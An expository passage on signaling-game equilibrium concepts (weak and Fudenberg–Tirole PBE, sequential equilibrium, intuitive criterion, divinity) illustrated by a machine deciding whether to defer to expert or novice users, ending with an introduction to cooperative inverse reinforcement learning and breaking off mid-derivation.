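Suppose the types separate fully, with experts picking Manual and novices picking Guided. Consistency then sets the machine's belief that the human is an expert to 1 after Manual and 0 after Guided, so the machine defers after Manual and steps in after Guided. The expert gets 3, the highest payoff available, but the novice gets 1 from Guided and would get 2 by picking Manual. The beliefs are right and the machine's replies are optimal, but the novice's strategy isn't optimal, so full separation isn't an equilibrium.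 Rasmusen finds a similar failure in another version of the market game. If only strong firms were expected to enter, the incumbent would share the market with any entrant, and weak firms would enter too.

Suppose every novice copies. The belief after Manual falls to the prior, 0.4, and the machine steps in. A novice then gets 0 from Manual and at least 1 from Guided, so novices stop copying. The belief after Manual rises to 1, the machine defers again, and novices resume copying. If the players keep responding to each other's last strategy, this cycle repeats. An equilibrium needs some novices to copy and others not to, which can only be optimal if both modes give a novice the same payoff.

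Let d_M and d_G be the probabilities that the machine defers after Manual and after Guided. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. If experts always pick Manual, only novices pick Guided. The belief after Guided is 0, the machine steps in, and d_G = 0.
2. A novice gets 2d_M from Manual and 1 from Guided. These are equal when d_M = 1/2.
3. The machine will randomize after Manual only if deferring and stepping in pay the same, which requires μ(expert | Manual) = 1/2.
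4. If novices pick Manual with probability n, Bayes' rule gives μ(expert | Manual) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6n). This equals 1/2 when n = 2/3.

So experts always pick Manual, two-thirds of novices join them, and the machine defers to half of those who pick Manual and to nobody who picks Guided. The incentives check out:

| Decision | Payoff from equilibrium choice | Payoff from alternative |
|---|---|---|
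| Expert | Manual: 2 | Guided: 0 |
| Novice | Manual: 1 | Guided: 1 |
| Machine after Manual | Defer: 0.5 | Step in: 0.5 |
| Machine after Guided | Step in: 1 | Defer: 0 |

The novice is indifferent, and so is the machine after Manual, so both are willing to randomize. For semi-pooling equilibria in general, the website Game Theory 101 recommends finding the receiver's probabilities from the sender's indifference, then working backward through Bayes' rule to find the sender's probabilities.

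Each side's behavior therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If Guided were worth 1.5 to novices instead of 1, they would still copy two-thirds of the time, but the machine would defer to three-quarters of Manual users. If experts made up a fifth of users instead of two-fifths, novices would copy only a quarter of the time, while the machine would still defer to half. With many users, no individual novice has to randomize, as long as two-thirds of novices pick Manual and the rest pick Guided.

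### Why there is no other equilibrium

For each type of human, the choice between Manual and Guided depends only on the difference between the two deferral probabilities, D = d_M − d_G. An expert gets 1 + 2d_M from Manual and 2d_G from Guided, so prefers Manual when D is above −1/2. A novice gets 2d_M from Manual and 1 + 2d_G from Guided, so prefers Manual only when D is above 1/2. This gives five cases: D is below −1/2, equal to −1/2, between −1/2 and 1/2, equal to 1/2, or above 1/2.

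| Assumed D | Expert picks | Novice picks | Machine's optimal reply | Resulting D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Manual | Manual | Steps in after Manual (belief 0.4) | 0 or less |
| Exactly 1/2 | Manual | Either | Depends on how many novices copy | 1/2 is possible |
| Between −1/2 and 1/2 | Manual | Guided | Defers after Manual, steps in after Guided | 1 |
| Exactly −1/2 | Either | Guided | Defers after Manual if any expert picks it, otherwise steps in after Guided | 0 or more |
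| Below −1/2 | Guided | Guided | Steps in after Guided (belief 0.4) | 0 or more |

Only D = 1/2 can reproduce itself. If every novice copied, the machine would step in after Manual, and D could not be positive. Some novices must therefore pick Guided, which gives d_G = 0 and d_M = 1/2. The last two steps of the derivation then fix n at 2/3, so the equilibrium is unique.

This argument uses only replies to modes that someone actually picks, so at a prior of 0.4 the game's only PBE is also its only Nash equilibrium. The extra conditions of PBE change the answer only when an equilibrium leaves some mode unused, as in the lockout example.

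### Who gains from the information

The machine earns 0.6 in equilibrium, because four-fifths of users pick Manual, where it is right half the time, and one-fifth pick Guided, where it is always right. It would also earn 0.6 by ignoring the mode and stepping in every time. The choice of mode still carries information, since the belief moves to 1/2 after Manual and to 0 after Guided, but novices copy experts just often enough that the machine gains nothing from it. The novice gets 1 in either case, while the expert gets 2 if the machine responds to the mode and 1 if it doesn't.

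The machine could do better if it could commit to a policy in advance. Suppose it promised to defer to 49% of Manual users and no Guided users, and everyone believed the promise. A novice would get 0.98 from Manual and 1 from Guided, so novices would pick Guided and experts Manual. The machine would earn 0.4 × 0.49 + 0.6 = 0.796. But every Manual user would then be an expert, so the machine would lower its payoff by stepping in on 51% of them. If it were free to reconsider, it would defer to them all, and novices who foresaw this would go back to copying the experts. Equilibrium assumes that the machine is free to reconsider, which here reduces its payoff by almost 0.2.

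### What inconsistent beliefs cost

A literal machine interprets actions as if the human ignored their effect on its belief. It might assume the habit used earlier, in which each type picks the suitable mode with probability 0.8. Its belief is then 0.727 after Manual, so it defers, and 0.143 after Guided, so it steps in. If people did have this habit, the machine would earn 0.8.

A novice who understands the machine gets 2 from Manual and 1 from Guided, so they always pick Manual. The expert gets 3 from Manual and also always picks it. The machine therefore defers to everyone, which is right only for the experts, so it earns 0.4.

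| Machine's rule | Machine's payoff if the human follows the 0.8 habit | Machine's payoff if the human responds to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Literal: defer after Manual, step in after Guided | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Always step in | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Equilibrium: defer after half of Manual choices, step in after Guided | 0.7 | 0.6 (with two-thirds of novices copying) |

In the 0.4 outcome, each player's strategy is optimal given what they believe. Deferring is optimal for the machine if its belief is 0.727, and copying is optimal if the machine defers. The assessment fails only because that belief is inconsistent with the human's actual strategy, from which Bayes' rule gives 0.4. Full separation had consistent beliefs but failed because one player wanted to change strategy. An equilibrium has to require both optimal strategies and consistent beliefs, since neither condition alone rules out both outcomes.

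The loss doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.8. A literal machine defers after Manual whenever it assumes a reliability above 0.6, and novices then exploit it fully. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it always steps in and earns 0.6, the same as in equilibrium, but its beliefs are still inconsistent. Experts and novices would then separate, but the machine wouldn't detect this and would miss the chance to defer to experts. In this game, overestimating the strength of the evidence does more harm than underestimating it. The comparison assumes that novices know how the machine works. Against people who follow the habit, the literal machine outperforms the equilibrium one by 0.1.

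### How much the argument for beliefs establishes

Stating a Nash equilibrium requires no beliefs beyond the prior. One can list every complete plan for the human and the machine, average the payoffs over types, and look for plans that are optimal against each other. In the running example, this finds the semi-pooling equilibrium without writing down μ. The belief of 1/2 after Manual is implicit in the averages.

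Milchtaich (2023) points out in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* that testing whether an action at an information set is sequentially rational requires a belief about how play got there. If nobody was expected to pick Manual, the strategies don't determine that belief, so the assessment has to specify it.

One can sometimes reject an action without knowing the belief. The lockout, for example, is worse than stepping in against both types. Some solution concepts are also defined without explicit beliefs. Selten's stricter concept, now called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, requires each strategy to remain optimal when the other players make rare mistakes. These mistakes give every history a positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere and the beliefs are implicit. According to Wolitzky, this approach and Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium predict the same outcomes for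 almost all payoffs. Milchtaich's definition uses the smallest sets of deviations that could have led to an information set. A strategy profile meets this definition only if it is a sequential equilibrium under every belief that Kreps and Wilson would allow, and some games have no such profile. Both definitions still involve beliefs implicitly, through the deviations they consider.

Requiring a belief is also much weaker than requiring a reasonable one. By a theorem in Bonanno's textbook, a strategy is optimal under some belief if and only if no other strategy, including a randomized one, does strictly better in every case. If any belief is allowed, the requirement therefore rules out only dominated strategies. Suppose the machine could refer the user to a supervisor and earn 0.4 whatever the user's type. Neither stepping in nor deferring always does better, because referral beats stepping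 in on an expert and beats deferring to a novice. But tossing a coin between the two earns 0.5 on average against either type, so no belief justifies the referral. If the referral earned 0.6, any belief between 0.4 and 0.6 would justify it.

Rasmusen shows what this freedom allows by raising the incumbent's payoff from fighting a weak entrant from 1 to 60. If weak and strong entrants are equally likely, fighting earns 30 on average and sharing the market earns 50. But in one perfect Bayesian equilibrium no one enters, because the incumbent would believe any entrant to be weak with probability 0.9 and would expect 54 from fighting. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude that belief, since no entry ever occurs. Rasmusen asks why weak firms should enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. Milchtaich thinks this shows an imbalance in the whole approach, because theorists choose off-path beliefs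 much as players choose strategies, but only have to justify the strategies.

### Existence in finite games

If a game has a finite number of possible positions and players remember what they have done and seen, it has at least one equilibrium, though that equilibrium may require randomizing. The running example, for instance, has no equilibrium in which everyone acts predictably. Bonanno derives the existence of weak PBE from that of sequential equilibrium, which satisfies stricter conditions. Manea's proof uses Selten's trembles.

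The proof first treats every information set as a separate player. In the running example, the players are the expert, the novice, the machine after Manual and the machine after Guided. Each player must take every available action with at least some small probability ε. The standard theorem on Nash equilibrium still applies to this restricted game. Since every history now has positive probability, Bayes' rule gives a belief at each one.

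With ε = 0.01, the expert picks Manual with probability 0.99 and the novice picks it with probability 0.66. After Manual, the machine believes the human is an expert with probability 0.5 and defers with probability 0.51. After Guided, those probabilities are 0.019 and 0.01. As ε shrinks toward zero, all these numbers approach the equilibrium found earlier. In other games they might not settle down as ε shrinks, but strategies and beliefs are finite lists of numbers between 0 and 1, so there is always some sequence of ε shrinking to zero along which they converge. At the limit, the strategies are still optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs still follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

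The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but a game can have several. With a prior of 0.9 in the same game, Manea finds two classes of equilibria, one in which both types pick Manual and one in which both pick Guided. Each class depends on what the machine would believe about a person who picked the other mode.

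## Beliefs after an action no type was expected to take

If no type of human ever takes the action the machine has just seen, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. Suppose 90% of users are experts and everyone, expert or novice, picks Manual. If a user then picks Guided, the rule gives

μ(expert | Guided) = (0.9 × 0) / (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0) = 0/0

which excludes no belief at all. But the machine still has to reply to Guided somehow, and users who expect a bad reply have a reason to avoid it.

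### Two equilibria when nine users in ten are experts

With experts this common, the machine does best to defer unless it can infer something about the user's type from the mode they pick. But it can't defer after both modes in equilibrium. If it did, experts would pick Manual and novices would pick Guided, and the machine would do better to step in whenever a user picked Guided. It can defer to everyone only if all users pick the same mode, either Manual or Guided, and they do so only if the machine would step in after the other one.

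| | Everyone picks Manual | Everyone picks Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in expert after the mode in use | 0.9, so the machine defers | 0.9, so the machine defers |
| Belief in expert after the unused mode | At most 1/2, so the machine steps in | At most 1/2, so the machine steps in |
| Expert's payoff (payoff from switching) | 3 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Novice's payoff (payoff from switching) | 2 (1) | 3 (0) |
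| Machine's average payoff | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Nobody gains by switching, and the machine's replies are optimal given its beliefs, so both columns describe perfect Bayesian equilibria. (At a belief of exactly 1/2, the machine may randomize, provided it defers no more than half the time.) If the belief after the unused mode were above 1/2, the machine would defer after that mode too. Novices would then deviate from the Manual equilibrium, and experts would deviate from the Guided one. Checking the five cases for D again yields no other equilibrium.

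The machine's payoff is the same in both equilibria, but the average user gets 2.9 in the Manual equilibrium and 2.1 in the Guided one. The Guided equilibrium also requires a less plausible belief. Suppose users occasionally pick the unused mode by mistake. In both equilibria, a machine that sees this must put the probability that the user is an expert at 1/2 or less. With nine experts to every novice, that belief is justified only if a novice makes the mistake at least nine times as often as an expert. This is plausible in the Manual equilibrium, where mistakenly picking Guided lowers a novice's payoff by 1 and an expert's by 3. It is less plausible in the Guided equilibrium, where mistakenly picking Manual lowers a novice's payoff by 3 and an expert's by 1.

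### Weak PBE and what it permits

Weak PBE puts no restriction on beliefs at histories with probability zero, so it allows both equilibria. In longer games it also allows beliefs that are hard to defend. Suppose everyone picks Manual, the machine's strategy is to defer, and the user then chooses a mode again. If a fault makes the machine step in instead, every later history has probability zero, so weak PBE lets the machine conclude from its own fault that the user is a novice.

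A modest fix is to apply Bayes' rule at every history the machine could have reached by changing only its own strategy. Milchtaich explains that this is reasonable because players remember their own actions, so the relative probabilities of the positions they may be in depend only on what the others did. Bonanno notes in his textbook that weak PBE also allows equilibria that are not subgame perfect.

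### Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave the definition that most economists have in mind when they speak of PBE. It covers finite games in which everyone sees every action and chance draws each player's type independently. Peck's Ohio State lecture notes on perfect Bayesian equilibrium set out a version with these conditions on beliefs:

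- Beliefs start at the prior, and all the other players hold the same belief about a given player's type.
- Only a player's own actions can change the others' belief about that player's type. Peck sums this up as "You can't signal what you don't know."
- If the current belief and the player's strategy give an action positive probability, Bayes' rule determines the next belief, even if the current belief itself followed a surprise.
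- If they give the action probability zero, the others may adopt any new belief, which then becomes the basis for further updating.

The machine can therefore learn nothing about the user from its own fault. Suppose everyone was expected to pick Manual, but a user picks Guided and the machine's belief in "expert" falls to 0.2. Suppose also that the user's strategy from then on is the earlier one, in which each type picks the suitable mode 80% of the time. If the user now picks Manual, the odds of "expert" rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the third condition requires a belief of 0.5, whereas weak PBE would also allow 0.99 or zero.

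A new belief can also bring back a type that the machine had ruled out. Suppose experts always start with Manual and novices with Guided, so a machine that sees Manual is certain the user is an expert. The user then picks Guided on the second move, when novices always pick it and experts never do. The user could be either type, since either a novice made a mistake on the first move or an expert made one on the second. The expert's term in Bayes' rule is 1 × 0 and the novice's is 0 × 1, so the total is zero and the conditions allow any belief. If all mistakes are equally likely, the odds on an expert return to the prior, 9 to 1.

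### Ranking histories by plausibility

Philosophers and computer scientists have their own theory of how to revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them. It is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who founded it in 1985. An agent ranks possibilities by plausibility in advance and, after a surprise, adopts the most plausible ones that still fit the evidence.

In *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, Bonanno ranks the histories of a game by plausibility, using one ranking for all players. Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible, and leaves its plausibility unchanged exactly when the strategy plays that action with positive probability. At an information set, the player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories in that set.

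In the Guided equilibrium, each type's choice of Guided would have rank 0. If a novice picking Manual has rank 1 and an expert picking Manual has rank 2, a machine that sees Manual becomes certain that the human is a novice. If both have rank 1, the machine gives each type some probability, but the ranking doesn't determine how much. If the expert had the lower rank for picking Manual, the Guided equilibrium would no longer be an equilibrium, but the conditions don't require that ranking.

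Bonanno shows that such rankings describe exactly which histories can have positive probability in Kreps and Wilson's stricter theory if they have one further property. It must be possible to number the ranks so that an unexpected action adds the same amount of implausibility at any two positions the player can't tell apart.

### Surprises about one thing and not another

A surprising deviation may still be uninformative in some respects. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions*, illustrates this with a game of information design. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither the sender nor the receiver sees it. The sender publicly picks an experiment, and the receiver sees the result and takes an action. Action 0 gives the receiver a payoff of 0. Action 1 gives the receiver a payoff of 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The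 sender wants the receiver to take action 1 in either state.

The sender's best experiment always reports 1 in state 1 and reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, the probability of state 1 is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, just enough for the receiver to take action 1. The receiver therefore takes action 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if the experiment always reveals the state.

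Yet the game has a weak PBE in which the sender picks the fully revealing experiment. The sender doesn't switch because the receiver, on seeing the other experiment produce a 1, would become certain that the state was 0. The sender's choice would then signal something the sender did not know. Fudenberg and Tirole's definition does not apply because this isn't one of the games they studied, which have observed actions and independent types.

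Watson's condition, plain consistency, lets the receiver update beliefs about independent matters separately. Before the game, the receiver treats the sender's choice and the state as independent. An unexpected experiment contradicts only what the receiver expected of the sender, so the receiver can still apply Bayes' rule to the state and gets 2/3. In every equilibrium that meets the condition, the sender picks the better experiment.

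Watson contrasts plain consistency with several recent definitions of PBE, including Bonanno's. In one example, a player learns that another player has taken one of two actions, which initially had probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. Plain consistency requires the updated probabilities to stay in the ratio 1 to 3, whereas the other definitions allow any ratio. But those definitions require more agreement between different players' beliefs, so neither approach is stricter in every respect.

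These distinctions matter for published work. Watson looked at ten articles on such games from the five leading general economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One never formally defined its version of PBE, and seven did not analyze a fully specified game. In the running example, though, plain consistency does not restrict the machine's belief after an unexpected choice of Manual, because the user knows their own type and the choice may well reflect it.

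### Limits of strategies with mistakes

Kreps and Wilson dealt with all zero-probability histories at once. They used sequences of strategies like those in the existence proof, where every action has positive probability at each step and the strategies converge to the equilibrium. They call an assessment consistent if its beliefs are the limit of the Bayesian beliefs along some such sequence. A sequential equilibrium is a consistent assessment that is also sequentially rational.

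A single sequence has to explain every belief, which can be restrictive. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses the definition for a market in which one side quotes a price and the other has a private signal of the asset's value. After an unexpected price, the beliefs that go with different signals must all come from the same sequence of quoting mistakes. Similarly, suppose that after each user chooses a mode, our machine gives them a test that experts pass 90% of the time and novices 50%. If the machine's belief that the user is an expert would be 0.2 after an unexpected choice of Manual and before the test, it must be 0.31 after a pass and 0.05 after a fail. Weak PBE would let the machine believe that users who passed are novices and users who failed are experts.

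In an example from Milchtaich, four players are each expected to choose R, and a fifth learns only that two of them chose L. Let p₁₂ be the probability that players 1 and 2 deviated, and so on for the other pairs. Since the players make their mistakes independently, p₁₂p₃₄ = p₁₃p₂₄ = p₁₄p₂₃ at every step of the sequence, and therefore in the limit. The fifth player cannot believe that the deviators were either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, with probability 1/2 each, because then p₁₂p₃₄ would be 1/4 and the other two products would be zero.

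Kreps and Wilson's definition allows for mistakes by players but not in chance moves, so a type with prior probability zero stays at zero after any unexpected action. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, also allows for mistakes in chance moves and finds that this enlarges the set of sequential equilibria. A machine could then attribute an unexpected action to a type of user that its prior had left out, such as an intruder.

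Constructing the sequences the definition requires is laborious in complex games, and the definition doesn't cover games with infinitely many actions. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) calls the definition "not algorithmically verifiable" and uses a weaker condition that a program can check.

Consistency has also been hard to interpret. Kreps and Wilson claimed that a single alternative guess about the strategies the other players had used could always explain a consistent belief, a property they called structural consistency. Kreps and Ramey found a counterexample. They also showed that even when such a guess exists, it may conflict with the assumption that nobody will deviate again.

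Milchtaich retells a game in which chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. Players 1 and 3 don't know which of them moves first. In equilibrium both quit, so player 2 never expects to move. If player 2 does get to move, the equilibrium reply is optimal only if player 2 gives each of the others a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 of being the one who failed to quit. A single set of strategies can explain that belief only if players 1 and 3 both continue with positive probability. But then the player who moves after player 2 might also continue, whereas under sequential rationality player 2 must expect that player to quit.

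Kreps and Ramey solve this by letting player 2 assign some probability to player 1 having deviated and some to player 3 having deviated. This makes the players' deviations correlated, and they point out that anyone who accepts this correlation may find it hard to reject others that consistency forbids. The problem does not arise when one human makes one choice. For example, a belief of 0.2 after an unexpected Manual can be explained by experts picking Manual 1% of the time and novices picking it 36% of the time.

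### When the definitions coincide

Limits do nothing to remove the Guided equilibrium. Suppose experts pick Manual by mistake with probability ε² and novices with probability ε. Then

μ(expert | Manual) = 0.9ε² / (0.9ε² + 0.1ε) = 9ε / (9ε + 1)

This probability is 0.47 when ε is 0.1, 0.08 when ε is 0.01 and 0.009 when ε is 0.001. In the limit, the machine is certain that anyone who picks Manual is a novice, so it steps in. The Guided equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium because the definition allows a mistake that loses less payoff to be rarer than one that loses more.

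Adjusting the two error rates can produce any belief from 0 to 1 after an unused mode. The same is true of any finite game in which the human moves once and the machine replies once, as long as the prior gives every type positive probability and the machine has no private information. In such games, weak PBE and sequential equilibrium coincide.

If the human moves several times, weak PBE is too permissive, but Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions allow the same beliefs as Kreps and Wilson's if the human has only two possible types and all actions are public. The machine's belief can then be described by a single number, such as the odds that the human is an expert. Suppose the machine is certain the human is an expert and then sees an action that experts never take. Along a sequence of strategies with mistakes, the odds on an expert before the action grow without limit, while the probability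 that an expert takes the action shrinks to zero. The updated odds can approach any value, depending on how fast that probability shrinks.

With three types, this freedom disappears. Suppose the user may be an expert, a novice, or an intruder, and the machine is certain the user is an expert. Experts never take actions X or Y, while novices and intruders take each half the time. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions allow the machine to become certain of a novice after X and of an intruder after Y, but Kreps and Wilson's do not, because novices and intruders are equally likely to take each action. If novices were ten times as likely as intruders just before the action, they must still be ten times as likely after X or Y.

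Even under the strictest of these definitions, beliefs after an unexpected action need not take payoffs into account. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) gives an example in which two players can each try a risky option or stay with a safe one. In one sequential equilibrium, if a player tries the risky option and then returns to the safe one, the other takes this as proof that the trial succeeded, even though a player whose trial had succeeded would earn less by going back. The paper therefore adds a condition to exclude such beliefs.

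### The intuitive criterion

In their beer-quiche paper, Cho and Kreps restrict the machine's belief by asking which types could have wanted to take the unexpected action. Suppose no type takes action a in equilibrium. For each type θ, consider the reply to a that is best for θ, among those that would be optimal for the machine under some belief. If even that reply gives θ less than the equilibrium does, the machine should give θ probability zero after seeing a. An equilibrium fails this test, called the intuitive criterion, if some type would then gain by taking a, whatever the machine believed about the remaining types.

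| | Payoff in equilibrium | Best possible payoff from the unused mode | Could this type gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided equilibrium, expert | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Guided equilibrium, novice | 3 | 2 | No |
| Manual equilibrium, expert | 3 | 2 | No |
| Manual equilibrium, novice | 2 | 3 | Yes |

In the Guided equilibrium, a novice already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from Manual. The machine must therefore believe that anyone who picks Manual is an expert, and defer. An expert who picked Manual would then get 3 instead of 2, so the equilibrium fails. In the Manual equilibrium, only a novice could gain from Guided, so the machine now has a reason to believe that anyone who picks it is a novice. The machine steps in, and the novice would get 1 instead of 2, so the equilibrium holds.

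Milchtaich's stricter standard requires a reply to be optimal for every consistent belief. Neither pooling equilibrium meets it, because the machine should defer if the human is an expert and step in if the human is a novice. If one first discards the beliefs that the intuitive criterion rejects, the Manual equilibrium meets the standard but the Guided one still doesn't.

The criterion has had its greatest influence on Michael Spence's model of education. In a simple version, workers have productivity 1 or 2, employers pay a wage equal to expected productivity, and education doesn't raise anyone's output. A level of education e costs a worker e divided by their productivity, so it's cheaper for the more productive workers. Peck's formulas give a separating equilibrium, in which only the more productive workers get educated, for every e between 1 and 2. There are also pooling equilibria, in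 which all workers get the same education. With equal numbers of each type, this may be any level up to 0.5, because employers would assume that anyone who chose a different level had low productivity.

The intuitive criterion leaves only the separating equilibrium with e = 1. A low-productivity worker can earn 1 with no education and would net less than 1 with any education level above 1, even at the top wage of 2. Employers should therefore accept an education level of 1.01 as proof of high productivity, which rules out any equilibrium in which high-productivity workers need more education than that.

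### Divinity

The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if that type could never gain from the unexpected action. Suppose we change the running example so that picking Manual also saves time worth 0.5 to any user, and Guided's better fit for novices is worth only 0.25 instead of 1. If everyone picks Guided and the machine defers, a novice gets 2.25. Manual with deferral would give a novice 2.5, so the criterion no longer excludes novices, and the machine may still step in after Manual.

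Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, compare how readily each type would switch to the unexpected action. In the changed example, an expert would gain from Manual if the machine deferred with probability above 0.25, while a novice would need a probability above 0.875. Whenever a novice would be willing to switch, an expert would strictly prefer to. Their concept, divine equilibrium, therefore requires that the machine's belief in "novice" after Manual not exceed the prior of 0.1. A stricter version, known as D1, sets that belief to zero. The machine defers under both versions, so the Guided equilibrium fails.

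Wolitzky explains that in Spence's model the intuitive criterion singles out the separating equilibrium with the least education only if there are two types of worker, whereas D1 does so for any number of types. Banks and Sobel prove that divine equilibria exist by relating them to Kohlberg and Mertens's theory of strategic stability. Cho and Sobel (1990) rely on the same theory for existence, but prefer to work with restrictions on beliefs because these are easier to understand.

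### The Stiglitz critique

Cho and Kreps defended their criterion with an imaginary speech. An expert who picks Manual could tell the machine that no novice would have any reason to do so. According to Wolitzky, the economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that if players can make such speeches, the game should include the speeches and the conclusions people draw from them.

If Manual proved that a user was an expert, all experts would pick it. Only novices would still pick Guided, and the machine would step in on them. A novice would then get 1 from Guided instead of 3, and could do better with Manual after all. This doesn't change the outcome in the running example, because if novices follow the experts to Manual, the result is the Manual equilibrium that the criterion selects anyway.

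Suppose that in Spence's model 90% of workers have productivity 2, nobody gets any education, and everyone earns 1.9. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium because a level of education just above 0.1 would supposedly prove high productivity. But if all the better workers got that education, the rest would earn only 1 without it and would do better to get it too, so it would no longer prove anything. In the equilibrium that the criterion selects, the better workers net 1.5 and the others 1, so every worker is worse off. It's hard to see why rational players should have to abandon the first equilibrium for the second because of an argument whose premise stops being true once people act on it.

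A good reply reaches similar conclusions without any speeches. Wolitzky describes work by Tommaso Denti in which the receiver must pay a small cost to observe the sender's action. In the Guided equilibrium, the machine never expects to see Manual, so it would save the cost by not looking at the mode. Its threat to step in after Manual would then not be credible, and experts would switch to Manual. The Manual equilibrium changes so that experts always pick Manual but a few novices pick Guided, just enough to make looking worthwhile. The share of those novices shrinks toward zero as the cost does.

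Another approach starts with players who are still learning how others behave. They experiment, so every action occurs sometimes, and players learn from experience what it signals. Clark and Fudenberg's version excludes every equilibrium that the intuitive criterion excludes, and some others. These models support the verdict on the Guided equilibrium better than the speech does, but they don't always support the criterion, since Denti's predictions sometimes differ from it.

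### When every type might take every action

If each type takes every action with positive probability, the denominator in Bayes' rule is never zero, and the rule determines the machine's belief about the human's type at every history. Histories that follow a move the machine was never supposed to make still have probability zero, but they cause no difficulty because the machine's own moves carry no information about the human.

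Many models of human behavior give every action a positive probability. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value given the human's goal and β measures how reliably the human picks the better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the human chooses the best ones more often. Mistakes remain possible at any finite β, but worse ones are rarer.

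This rule removes the Guided equilibrium. Whatever the machine's strategy, Manual is worth 2 more to an expert, relative to Guided, than it is to a novice. Experts are therefore always more likely to pick it, the machine's belief after Manual is always above 0.9, and it defers. With β = 3, the game has a single equilibrium, close to the Manual one:

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Manual | 0.9999 | 0.953 |
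| Probability of Guided | 0.0001 | 0.047 |

The machine's belief that the human is an expert is 0.904 after Manual and 0.023 after Guided, so it defers after Manual and steps in after Guided. If β is below about 1.2, choices are so noisy that the machine defers after either mode.

However, the modeler can still choose beliefs indirectly, by choosing an error model. Suppose both types press the wrong button 1% of the time, regardless of how much payoff they lose. Then nine in ten of the users who pick Guided by accident are experts. The machine would want to defer to them, so some novices would pick Guided on purpose to benefit from that. In equilibrium, novices pick Guided 9% of the time, and the machine defers to half of those who pick it. If instead experts press Manual by mistake with probability 0.0001 and novices with probability 0.01, the Guided equilibrium returns. Beliefs follow Bayes'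 rule at every history in all three models.

Noise can also change which outcomes are possible. Peck's notes include an example by Kyle Bagwell in which a leader moves first and a follower observes the move. If the follower observes it perfectly, the leader can commit to an action that earns 5. If the follower sometimes misreads it, however rarely, the only equilibrium without randomizing gives the leader 4. A follower who expects the committed action attributes any other observation to noise and doesn't react, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. Equilibria with randomizing restore the leader's advantage.

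Beliefs after rare actions are the weak point for a designer because they depend on the ratio of two very small probabilities, and data on ordinary behavior give little information about either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* leaves such actions out of its analysis. In its block-building task, placing a block far from the structure is exponentially unlikely under every goal, and the paper notes that a robot seeing this would typically lose confidence in its model and choose not to act.

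## When human and machine want the same thing

In the running example, novices copy experts because they want the machine to defer, while the machine would rather step in when the human is a novice. Suppose instead that the machine receives the human's payoff. The human then gains nothing by leaving the machine with a worse belief, and both share any benefit from a better one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game like this to study how a robot can help a person whose goals it still has to learn. Researchers call it CIRL or an assistance game.

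### The assistance game

An assistance game has a set of world states s and a set of actions for each player. T(s′ | s, a, r) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the human takes action a and the machine takes action r. At the start, chance draws a state and a type θ from a distribution that both players know, and only the human sees θ. In every round both players receive the same payoff u(s, a, r; θ), and both want to maximize the expected total

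E[ Σ_t γ^t · u(s_t, a_t, r_t; θ) ]

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later payoffs count for less. In the original version the players act at the same time in each round and then see each other's actions. Later versions often let one of them move first.

A literal machine is one that infers people's goals by inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that assumes people act as if the machine weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a person facing a literal machine often shouldn't act that way, even though both want the same outcome.

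In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they value more, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A literal robot, which assumes the human behaves this way, estimates θ at 0.25 after seeing two staples, because that is the average of the values below 0.5. It then makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

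Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. The human does better by giving up 0.02 at first to correct the robot's estimate. The same holds for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. If the robot learns of this habit, its estimates change slightly but its best replies do not, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

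Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid to show it which places are valuable. A demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best place and stayed there, while one who took it into account visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the second kind of demonstration left the robot with better estimates on every measure. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way.

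### One planner for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of strategies by replacing the two players with an imaginary coordinator. The method comes from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), which covers teams whose members share only some of their information. The coordinator sees only what both players see. In each round it chooses an action for the machine and a rule δ for the human, which assigns an action to every type. The human, who knows their own type θ, takes the action that δ assigns to it.

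The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it keeps a belief μ over types. When it sees the human take action a, it eliminates every type to which the rule gave a different action and rescales the rest:

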